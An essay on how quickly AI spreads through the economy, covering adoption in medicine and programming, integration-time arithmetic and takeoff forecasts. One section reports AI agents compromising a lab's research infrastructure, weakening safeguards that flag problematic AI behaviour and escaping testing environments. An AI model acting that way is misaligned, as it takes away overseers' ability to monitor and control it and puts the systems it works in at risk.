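In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Narayanan notes in his slides that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and that nobody has identified an ability that explains this growth. But the number of radiologists is a poor measure of how much radiology uses AI, just as the number of horses was a poor measure of the spread of railways. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

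The American Medical Association's surveys of American doctors and the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, allow a more direct comparison. The last column is calculated on the assumption that everyone eventually adopts AI.

| Who, and for what | Earlier share | Later share | Implied Δt in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, any use of AI at work | 38% (2023) | 66% (2024) | About 4 |
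| Doctors, help with diagnosis | 11% (2023) | 12% (2024) | About 45 |
| Programmers, any use of AI at work | 44% (2023) | 79% (2025) | Under 6 |

By headcount, doctors took up AI at least as fast as programmers did. They used it largely for tasks such as writing up dictated notes, while its use in diagnosis barely rose. The 45-year estimate for diagnosis is very uncertain, because each survey asked only about a thousand doctors. The true rise could have been three or four percentage points, which would shorten the estimate to about 14 years. Even so, the same doctors in the same hospitals adopted AI several times faster for paperwork than for diagnosis.

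Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. They think doctors should explore using AI for diagnosis, since even unreliable AI can catch mistakes. Arranging payment can add further delay. In April 2018 the FDA authorised the first device that could diagnose a diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, but American clinics had no dedicated billing code for it until 2021.

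Programming differs from medicine mostly in how easily AI's mistakes can be found and undone. A programmer can run the code, see it fail and undo the change within minutes, and most companies already had automatic tests and a record of every earlier version. The code is also in one place, as text, and nobody needs a licence to write it. This helps explain the surge in AI-written code on GitHub. In medicine, treatment can rarely be undone, and a hospital may not learn for months that a diagnosis was wrong.

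The April 2025 essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as hard to measure but apparently modest. Programming agents improved, and that description was out of date in about a year. The gap between ability and reliability can therefore close much faster than it did for cars when people can check the results quickly. Because the advantage comes from quick checking and not from software itself, AI's path in aircraft or pacemaker software, which must be formally certified, will probably be closer to its path in medicine.

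### Can AI go round slow institutions?

The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that competition will speed up adoption. Second Thoughts suggests that nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries or firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, may outcompete cautious ones. Unruh's history of new entrants supports this, as does Waymo, which was not founded by a taxi company.

Replacement by new firms is slow in an economy as large as America's, however. Firms in their first year employ only about 2% of American private-sector workers. If every new firm relied on AI from its first day, no old firm ever changed, and new firms as a group kept the share of jobs they started with, half of all workers would be in AI-based firms after

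ln(0.5) / ln(0.98) ≈ 34 years

Competition can move faster than that only if it frightens established firms into changing or if a few new firms grow enormously. New firms also sometimes need the established ones. In Austin and Atlanta, for example, people book Waymo's cars through Uber. New firms make the least difference where the rules are strictest, because a new hospital needs licensed doctors just as an old one does. In law, Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the gain from AI to be lost as both sides of a dispute use it to produce more work for each other.

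Employees also use AI without waiting for permission. This is one of the clearest differences from electricity, since no weaver could bring his own motor to the mill. Bonney and colleagues' survey picked up this unofficial use. But a worker's private account generally can't access the company's records, change who has to approve a payment or accept liability for an error. Unofficial use therefore spreads AI quickly through writing and research but does little to reorganise the firm. It may still shorten the delay, because staff who have practised for two years will need less training when their employer does reorganise.

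Places without old systems can switch first, as southern Europe moved away from coal before England did. AI use hasn't followed that pattern so far, since poorer countries are behind in Microsoft's figures. A country without old hospital software often also lacks the digital records that AI needs.

Driverless taxis reached a similar scale within months of each other in the United States and China, which both have plenty of old systems but very different governments. The Chinese company Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, six months after Waymo reached the same number. The companies' own counts may not be exactly comparable, but the timing resembles that of American and Soviet railways and suggests that the state of the technology mattered more than either country's rules.

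Moving early has its own risk. Fouquet describes how the Indian state of Kerala, which had cheap hydropower in the 1930s, used it to attract chemical factories. By the 1980s the dams couldn't supply more power, importing fuel was expensive, and the industries that had made Kerala grow faster than its neighbours were holding it back. A government that designs its public services around one company's AI model could get stuck in the same way if the price rises or a better model needs a different design.

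## Can AI speed up its own adoption?

People had to install every steam engine and electric motor, and David attributed part of American factories' long delay in electrifying to a shortage of people who could do that work. A capable AI agent might do the equivalent work itself. If it did, one of the main causes of past delays would disappear, and the speed at which coal and electricity spread would be a poor guide to AI.

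### The skilled newcomer

Readers raised this objection when Crawford published his forecast that AI would take decades to change the economy. A commenter, quetzal_rainbow, wrote that people had been the bottleneck in every earlier transition because they had to improve the technology and fit it into the economy. The commenter added that anyone could ask a sufficiently capable agent to integrate itself.

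Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed and said the forecast depends on whether one compares AI to a new technology or to an educated, enterprising immigrant. He said new technologies take decades to integrate into the economy, while such an immigrant takes years, months or even weeks, because the immigrant finds opportunities without anyone redesigning the economy first. Byrnes added that no AI could yet do this, and thought it would need a new type of learning algorithm. Another reader doubted that the typical immigrant settles in so fast, since a newcomer can pick up odd jobs at once but takes much longer to run an important desk at a bank.

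In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to the textbook words "labor" and "capital". Economists who classify AI as capital, like steam engines, will expect it to sit idle until workers put it to use.

The essayist Gwern Branwen distinguished tools that help a worker from substitutes that replace one. Artists may take decades to master an image editor, but their employers can switch to an image generator within minutes of its release. Gwern had been asking artists to design decorative initial letters for a website, and expected this to take thousands of dollars and months of correspondence. Gwern dropped the search the same night that image generators became good enough. This was an unusually easy case, because one person made the decision, nobody else's work depended on the letters, and a bad one did no harm. Diesel locomotives were also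 direct substitutes, but their turnover time on American railways was still 12 years.

Another commenter offered the most easily tested version of this argument. Fitting a new technology into existing work takes a certain number of hours of competent engineering, so if AI supplies those hours, adoption takes less calendar time.

### The remote worker, two years on

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known form of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a few months before Crawford's essay. He thought that by about 2027 companies might be able to take on a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a firm like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the firm's software and works independently for weeks to finish a project. He also thought such agents might be available before firms had finished the tedious work of fitting weaker models into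 their business, in which case much of the economic gain would come suddenly.

Something like this has started to happen inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measured the same surge by the price of the agents' output.

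OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "intern" seems about right, because people still choose the priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents produce.

OpenAI is also close to the easiest place to adopt agents, because it makes them, much of its work is code, and its staff know better than almost anyone how to use them. For American firms in general, the Census figures imply a turnover time of about ten years and show no sign of adoption speeding up. So Aschenbrenner's jump has appeared in at least one lab but not yet in the wider economy.

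### A model of integration time

The engineering-hours argument can be written as a formula:

integration time = W + H / A

W is waiting time that more labour cannot shorten, such as a regulator's review or a trial period. H is the hours of work the change requires, and A is the hours available per year.

Suppose an insurance company wants to rebuild its claims department around AI. The job needs 60,000 hours of work, and the company can spare ten people for 2,000 hours a year each. Approvals and testing take two years.

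without AI: 2 + 60,000 / 20,000 = 5 years
with ten times the hours: 2 + 60,000 / 200,000 = 2.3 years

Ten times as much labour makes the project a little over twice as fast. Unlimited labour would still leave two years. Computer scientists know this result as Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who applied it to adding processors to a computer. If w is the share of the original time that AI can't shorten, and AI does the rest m times as fast, then

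speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / m)

| Share of the original time that AI can't shorten | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times as fast | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 40%, as in the insurance example | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The example overstates how much AI can speed up the project, because the company's own staff must do some of the 60,000 hours of work. They must explain how they handle odd cases, decide between designs, check the results and learn the new routine. If these tasks make up a fifth of the hours and go no faster than before, the project takes about 2.8 years. A further tenfold increase in AI labour would then save less than three months.

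AI could also reduce H itself. Second Thoughts suggests that AI may be flexible enough to adapt to a job as it stands, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure the job. For example, an agent can read the same forms and use the same screens as a clerk, an adaptability that motors lacked when factories ran on overhead shafts.

Cheaper integration should also lead firms to start sooner, an effect the formula leaves out. If agents did four-fifths of the hours at a tenth of the cost, the installation cost would fall by 72%. By the trade-off Mansfield found between cost and profit, that saving would speed up adoption about as much as making the project 4.6 times as profitable. His sample was small and the cost figures here are invented, but earlier starts may matter more than the time saved on each project.

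*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a survey of AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Taken literally, the 69-year gap is hard to explain, because machines that outperform people at every task would also be better at installing machines, and approval processes are unlikely to take that long. The wording of the questions may account for part of the gap, since Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years. Some respondents may also have been thinking of laws that limit automation, or of jobs that people will want other people to do.

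### What agents finish without help

OpenAI publishes unusually detailed figures that help show how much labour AI agents add. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish staff-assigned research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

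| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers. Writing that code is probably closer to integration work, because the code has to fit a live system that other people depend on.

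A success rate turns into saved labour only after someone has checked the work. Take a task that would occupy a person for three hours, and suppose that checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour and that the person starts again from nothing if it failed. The expected human time is

0.5 + (1 − success rate) × 3

That comes to 2.1 hours for the typical short task (46% success rate), 2.75 hours for serving code (25%), and 1.1 hours for monitoring (79%). Researchers therefore get about 1.4 times as much done per hour on the typical short task, hardly any more on serving code, and 2.7 times as much on monitoring. This understates the gain, since people usually correct an agent without redoing the whole job. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention.

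The researchers' own valuation of coding agents implies a similar figure. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents. If output rises in proportion to headcount, agents let 60 people do the work of 100, a multiplier of about 1.7. That would cut five years to 3.8 in the insurance example. OpenAI was already running more than three agent-workdays per human workday in August, so each agent-workday was apparently worth about a fifth of a researcher's day.

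This kind of labour is also expensive. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of it a day at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is far more than most firms could spend per office worker.

The success rates are rising quickly, though. If the odds of success keep growing at the rate they did between March and October, agents will finish 90% of the tasks in both groups by early 2028, around the time OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. This projection uses only two data points, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

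Models do better on tests of ability than on this delegated work. The research organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and say that if a recent acceleration continued, models could handle week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027. On OpenAI's real tasks, the length at which models succeeded half the time was still at or below two to four hours in October. Real tasks often come with vague instructions and no automatic marking. METR has also found that its tests are becoming less informative, as it reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

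### Moving old software

Software migration, moving a program from one framework or data format to another, is the closest thing to integration that companies have timed. Airbnb reported in 2025 that it had used language models to convert nearly 3,500 test files from one testing tool to another in six weeks, a job it had expected to take a year and a half of engineering time. The automated process converted three-quarters of the files within four hours and 97% after four days of adjustments, and engineers finished the rest themselves.

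Google found a smaller gain in a harder migration. In 2024 it reported that AI had written about 80% of the code changes needed to lengthen identification numbers across a large part of its software, and its engineers estimated that the total time had fallen by half. Writing the changes was evidently only part of the job, since people still had to find every affected place, check each change and introduce it without breaking live services.

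*Measuring the impact of AI coding tools*, a newsletter from DX, which sells software for tracking programmers' output, describes the same effect on a larger scale. In a study of more than 100,000 developers, coding agents raised the number of code changes by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only about 20 to 30%. The researchers attributed the gap to bottlenecks where people review, combine and release the code.

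By Amdahl's law, if writing code became 2.8 times as fast and releasing software 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, writing code had taken up only about 26 to 36% of the original time. Instant coding would then raise releases by at most 35 to 55%, unless the other steps also got faster. The true share may be larger, because the 2.8 figure (a 180% increase) is the top of the range and some of the extra code changes may be trivial.

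Agents can also review code and run tests, so the remaining steps could get faster too. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main limit on progress, with computing capacity as another limit. Each time agents speed up one step, the total gain depends more on the steps they haven't sped up.

### Who gives an agent the keys?

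An AI agent can't reorganise a claims department until someone gives it access to the claims. Setting up an account takes minutes, but the decision may take months, because whoever grants access may be held responsible for what the agent does. Approvals can also slow each job. An agent that has to ask permission ten times and waits an hour for each answer spends ten hours waiting, however fast it works.

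This obstacle may get worse as AI improves. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, restored it with significant restrictions, and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it confined Astra, its most capable model, to more secure environments because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, staff cut the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in this kind of training by a further 59% and shifted much of it to other models.

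EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, and that California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. A bank manager has good reason to consider these incidents when deciding whether to let an agent move customers' money. OpenAI says that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

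Liability depends more on an agent's record and the law than on the agent's intelligence. An AI company could agree to pay for its agents' mistakes, as a contractor does, and a long safe record would make those mistakes cheaper to insure against. But a better model may have a shorter record than the one it replaces. If a supplier releases a new model every few months, customers may have to choose between the most capable agent and the one whose failures they understand.

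### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so no model can learn it by reading. In the insurance company, this might include which repair garages inflate their bills, or which manager has to hear about a large claim before it goes through.

Better AI weakens this objection more than any of the others. A capable agent can learn as a new employee does, by asking, watching, making small mistakes and remembering the corrections. Interviewing 300 staff for an hour each would take one consultant about two months, but copies of an agent working in parallel could do it in a day, using 300 hours of staff time. They would still miss some knowledge, because people can't always put a skill into words, and staff who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to help.

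Copying also helps afterwards. Second Thoughts cites a proposal by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company could run a million AI copies of its star engineers, with their judgment and unwritten knowledge intact. An insurer could train an agent in one branch and put copies in all the others. Its competitors would still have to train their own agents from the beginning, because no company wants to share what its agent has learned.

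OpenAI's researchers report that agents are already good at troubleshooting the company's internal systems. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and the questions apparently didn't move to another channel run by people. The need for support slows the spread of new tools, and this is a small but direct example of AI meeting that need.

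### Tests that take real time

In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Luis Garicano said that researchers could produce any number of new ideas for proteins and still not have a medicine until the US Food and Drug Administration approved one. Doctors then have to learn to use it. He thinks people in Silicon Valley underestimate such delays because they mostly see AI used for coding, its best application. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experiments on people and institutions have social costs, so societies probably won't allow AI developers to scale up such experiments quickly.

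No model can observe the five-year effects of a drug in less than five years. Better AI can still cut the total wait by reducing the number of failed attempts. If a company tests one candidate after another, the average time to its first success is

years = length of each trial / chance that a trial succeeds

If each trial takes two years and has a one-in-four chance of success, a company running trials one at a time would wait eight years on average for a success. If AI picked better candidates and raised the chance to one in two, the average wait would fall to four years, though each trial would still take two. A richer company could also run four of the original trials at once and have a 68% chance of at least one success within two years.

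Simulation can replace some physical tests, but only where engineers already understand the system well enough to simulate it. They often do for electronic circuits, less often for city streets and rarely for the human body.

Offices have similar waits. A firm that replaces its payroll system may want to run the old and new ones side by side through a tax year-end. AI can't make the year-end come sooner, but it can run last year's records through the new system over a weekend. If the results match, a cautious finance director might agree to a three-month trial instead of a twelve-month one. In this case W depends partly on how much evidence the director considers enough, and better evidence can shorten it.

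## What do these timescales imply for forecasts of AI takeoff?

Even if agents do much of the integration work, approvals, trials and staff training will take time, and a forecast of takeoff has to allow for it. Most forecasters focus instead on T, the year in which AI becomes good enough. The turnover time Δt is roughly how long the economy then takes to respond.

### A date and a duration

Suppose that in year T, AI becomes able to do a large body of work and already does 1% of it. On a logistic curve, AI's share reaches 10% about 0.55 × Δt after T and 50% about 1.05 × Δt after T.

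| Δt in years | A case with a similar Δt | 10% of the work, if T is 2029 | Half, if T is 2029 | Half, if T is 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Programmers taking up AI tools | 2032 | 2034 | 2041 |
| 10 | American firms taking up AI | 2034 | 2039 | 2046 |
| 25 | Electrifying Soviet railway track | 2043 | 2055 | 2062 |
| 50 | Building the American railways | 2056 | 2081 | 2088 |

If two forecasters disagree by seven years about the arrival date T, all their later dates shift by seven years. Changing Δt from 5 to 50 years shifts the date when AI does half the work by 47 years. Even forecasters who agree on T will differ by 16 years on that date if one expects a Δt of 10 years and the other 25. The arrival date matters more than Δt only if everyone agrees that Δt lies within a narrow range, such as 5 to 10 years.

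The halfway date also depends on the starting share. If AI did only 0.1% of the work in year T, the halfway date would come about half of Δt later, a delay of 26 years in the slowest case. If firms had already given 10% of the work to earlier, weaker models, they would reach half in 0.5 × Δt, or by T+5 for a Δt of 10 years. Slow, partial adoption now could shorten the wait later, since firms would at least have accounts, contracts and some practice.

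### Davidson's model and its successors

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the model that most later work on takeoff starts from in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He assumes that AI's abilities rise continuously with the compute used to train it. In his model, as AI takes over more research, it speeds up the improvement of chips and software, which makes the next model better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his central result is that it takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and less than a year more to reach significantly superhuman AI.

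Those three years are the time between two levels of AI ability, so they don't include the time employers take to start using it. If the share of work AI actually did rose from 20% to 99% in three years, Δt would be about two years. In Mansfield's and Davies's samples, only the tin can in American brewing spread that fast.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the model's results depend heavily on guesses about how quickly and completely AI can automate research. They add that nobody has systematically replicated the model. A later reviewer of Davidson's post still called it, "unfortunately", the best model of takeoff in the world. Since then, researchers have mostly worked on the model's two halves separately.

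The AI Futures Project forecast the part of AI takeoff that happens in laboratories. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland discussed the components of the project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. They include how quickly the tasks AI can complete get longer, how quickly effective compute (compute adjusted for better software) grows, and how long it takes to get from superhuman programmers to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. None of these has to wait for ordinary firms to adopt anything.

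### GATE and the cost of building quickly

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea et al., 2025) models the economic side by simulating a planner who each year divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. More chips and better software allow larger training runs, which let AI do more tasks. Output then rises, leaving more to invest, in what Epoch AI calls an "automation feedback loop".

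One setting, taken directly from Davidson, is the gap between the compute at which AI begins to automate work noticeably and the compute at which it can automate everything. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, a thousandfold gap takes three years to cross.

The planner can't build instantly. In *GATE* the cost of adding capital is

cost = x + a × x² / (2K)

where K is the existing stock, x is the amount added in a year, and a is set to one year. Adding 10% to the stock costs 10.5% of its value, and doubling it in a year costs 150%. Erdil and colleagues explain the setting by saying that an investor who spent as much as the whole stock is worth would lose about 70% of the money to adjustment costs. Their formula gives the reverse: about 73% would become new capital and 27% would be lost. So the brake on investment is much weaker than their description suggests.

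The value of *a* comes from history, mainly a study of the British economy between 1970 and 2000, which found values between 1 and 3. But British firms in those years were mostly expanding their stock of equipment by a few per cent a year, using equipment they already understood. That is weak evidence about what it costs to double an economy's machinery in a year, and no evidence about new technology.

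A stricter version applies to chips, in which costs rise more than quadratically with the speed of expansion and the stock of chips loses 30% of its value every year. *GATE* cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for chip factories, much shorter than TSMC's in Arizona.

Adoption has no such cost, so once AI can do a task, the planner uses it wherever that pays. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that critics pointed out this omission and the absence of robotics. On the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The same settings put optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, over thirty times what the four largest American spenders expect to spend in 2026.

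Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth in the model still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. They took this as a reason to expect faster growth than they had before building the model.

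A rough calculation shows what adoption delays would do to numbers like these. Suppose AI could do 30% of tasks in unlimited quantity and everyone who used to do them moved to the other 70%. With *GATE*'s default settings, output would rise by about 80% before anyone added ordinary capital. If firms took up that AI along a logistic curve, and output rose in step, the largest yearly boost to growth would be

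ln(1.8) × 1.1 / Δt ≈ 0.65 / Δt

That is 13 percentage points a year for a Δt of 5 years, 6.5 points for 10, 2.6 points for 25 and 1.3 points for 50. Depending on how fast it spreads, the same AI could cause an unmistakable boom or a few decades of moderately faster growth. AI would keep improving while firms adopted it, so the true figures would be higher, but the gap between the cases would remain.

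### When the slowest tasks set the pace

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He still expects only modest effects on growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares production to a chain whose weakest links limit the whole. Computers invert matrices quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the links.

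The mathematics is short. If AI supplies unlimited quantities of tasks that make up a share s of the economy, total work done rises to

(1 − s)^(1/ρ) times its old level

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly the remaining tasks hold things up. The table assumes that displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of work AI does without limit | Total work, if ρ = −1 | Total work, at GATE's default of ρ = −0.65 |
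|---|---|---|
| 2%, roughly software's share of the American economy | 1.02 times | 1.03 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 12 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes at the end, so a delay in the last fifth of the work holds back far more of it than a delay in the first fifth. This counts against forecasts of early growth from AI in offices while care homes and building sites change slowly.

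The result is also extremely sensitive to ρ. The estimates that Erdil and colleagues drew on correspond to values from about −1.2 to −0.15. If AI did 80% of the work, total work would increase less than 4-fold at −1.2 and more than 40,000-fold at −0.15. These estimates come from economies where nothing was in unlimited supply, so the right values for AI may be higher or lower.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to American growth. They found that, within tasks, machine productivity has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation therefore raises growth by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, automation accounts for about half of past growth, and AI may bring explosive growth after a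 delay of about 75 years.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives the same paper's nearer-term figures, with output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. A 4% gain by 2040 is less than 0.3 points a year. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were more optimistic than the economists, expecting AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in three years, or almost 0.5 points a year.

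Jones and Tonetti also considered much faster cases. In the fastest, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then. The disagreement is largely about when automation happens, and Bayesian Investor thinks Jones isn't willing to imagine it happening early enough.

| Model | Main result | What slows things down | How firms adopt AI |
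|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | About three years from 20% of jobs to all of them | The compute and research needed for better AI | Left out of the headline figure |
| GATE | 23% growth in 2027, on default settings | The rising cost of adding chips and capital quickly | As soon as it pays |
| Jones and Tonetti | Output 4% higher by 2040 | Tasks that only people can do | At a pace drawn from past automation |

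Only the last of these makes real use of past delays in adoption, and it does so indirectly. A machine raises measured productivity only after firms start using it, so the historical pace of automation includes the decades that factories spent on shafts and belts. If AI installs itself faster than firms installed earlier machines, this pace is too slow for AI. None of the three takes a turnover time as an input, so we can't simply enter 10 or 50 years and compare the forecasts.

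### Ability can run ahead of the economy

Slow diffusion delays AI's economic effects, but it may not delay improvements in AI. Sarma and colleagues treat these as separate disagreements among experts and give a precise definition of "takeoff" for each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, with "fast" meaning minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff is very fast. Δt has a large effect on the date of a takeoff in Christiano's sense but may hardly affect the date of one in Bostrom's.

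AI laboratories can adopt AI about as quickly as anyone could, and their failed experiments don't injure patients or passengers. At OpenAI, the surge in agents' working hours relative to researchers' hours in the summer of 2026 implies a Δt of under a year, compared with about ten years for American firms. An agent's hour is worth much less than a person's, but counting each one as a constant fifth of a researcher's hour would lower agents' share of hours at both dates without changing Δt.

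Sarma and colleagues note that if a laboratory went through such a takeoff, outsiders would see little of it until the company decided to release something.

### Research needs money from somewhere

The main reply is that laboratories depend on the rest of the economy for revenue, chips and power. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers, allow a rough test. They estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year because of three trends, each given as a yearly multiple:

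cheaper chips × more spending × better software = 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, the yearly multiple would be 4.5. Over five years that compounds to a factor of about 1,800, compared with 180,000 if all three trends continued. Measured in powers of ten, progress would be a little over 60% as fast. The actual slowdown would be larger, because better software comes partly from experiments that need compute.

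AI spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long without customers. At that rate, the four big American spenders' $730 billion in 2026 would pass $11 trillion in 2029. Potlogea and Ho estimate that the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, so this would be more than a fifth of all wages. The four companies' spending is already growing more slowly than 2.5-fold a year, although their budgets include things other than AI.

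Investors spent on this scale before most firms had changed how they work, so revenue from diffusion has to catch up with that spending eventually, but not immediately. AI capabilities can therefore advance most independently of their economic effects over the next few years, and less so as each generation of models costs more.

A software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software so quickly that it needs few extra chips, would remove the link almost completely. *GATE* can't represent this because, according to Potlogea and Ho, software in the model could improve a hundredfold or more in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000%. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends on something close to such an explosion. Genewein and colleagues think this kind of loop could in principle produce growth that keeps speeding up, but that frictions normally turn it into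 an S-curve long before it becomes infinite. They say nobody knows when the frictions would set in, and recommend tracking how much AI research AI does.

### Factories that build factories

Even superintelligence would have to act through machines to change the physical economy. In their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that this change could also be fast. They think AI could first raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robots would then replace the workers, and fully automated factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year.

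Past growth puts that in perspective.

| What doubled | When | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use worldwide | 2024 growth rate | 8 years |
| The fastest-growing East Asian economies | Peak years, twentieth century | 6 years |
| The American economy at war | 1941 to 1943 | About 4 years |
| New energy sources, up to 1% of world supply | Twentieth century | 3 years |
| American car output | 1900 to 1910 | 22 months |
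| American aircraft output | 1940 to 1943 | 13 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre | Since August 2024 | 7 months |

Output of a single product has often doubled every year or two, but no whole economy has grown that fast. Makers of one product can draw workers, steel and factory space from the rest of the economy, as aircraft makers did from the car industry. Robot production could grow that way while robots are rare, and a one-year doubling time would then be remarkable but not unprecedented. It would be unprecedented once robots made up much of industry, because robot makers could no longer draw those resources from elsewhere.

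The arithmetic of self-copying factories shows how much would have to change. If an industry reinvests everything it makes, it grows at

(yearly output ÷ capital) − depreciation

*GATE* puts world output at $110 trillion, capital at $450 trillion and depreciation at 6.5% a year. Even if nobody consumed anything, capital would grow by about 18% a year and take nearly four years to double. Doubling in one year would require roughly three times as much output from each dollar of capital, or more than four times as much with *GATE*'s adjustment costs.

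That may be possible for some factories. Houses and roads make up a good part of the $450 trillion but don't build robots, and an automated plant can run all night. But self-copying factories would also need mines, chip plants and power stations, which require a lot of capital and take years to build. Davidson and Hadshar's figure seems reasonable for a robot assembly line but optimistic for its supply chain.

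### Forecasters in late 2026

On 27 November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a co-author of GATE, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Both thought either probability was high enough to demand a serious plan.

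| Forecaster | Forecast | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence in 2027 | Ability |
| Christiano | One chance in three, within a year, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Ability |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Ability |
| Erdil | Full automation, median 2040 | Ability, use or both |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 | Economic effect |
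| Jones and Tonetti | Output 4% higher by 2040 | Economic effect |

Christiano's figure comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) and is conditional on nobody slowing development. Most of the forecasts can't directly contradict each other, because some are about laboratories and others about national accounts. Kokotajlo and Jones could both be right about the next few years if adoption is slow enough, though probably not for long after that.

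Erdil's date would require fast diffusion if he means work that AI actually does. Going from 1% to 99% of a body of work takes about 2.1 × Δt. If AI able to do all of the work arrived as early as 2030, finishing by 2040 would need a Δt of under five years, and a later arrival would need an even shorter one. By contrast, the survey of AI researchers implies a 69-year gap between human-level machines and full automation. If that gap were entirely due to diffusion, Δt would be 33 years, almost the same as for electric motors in American factories.

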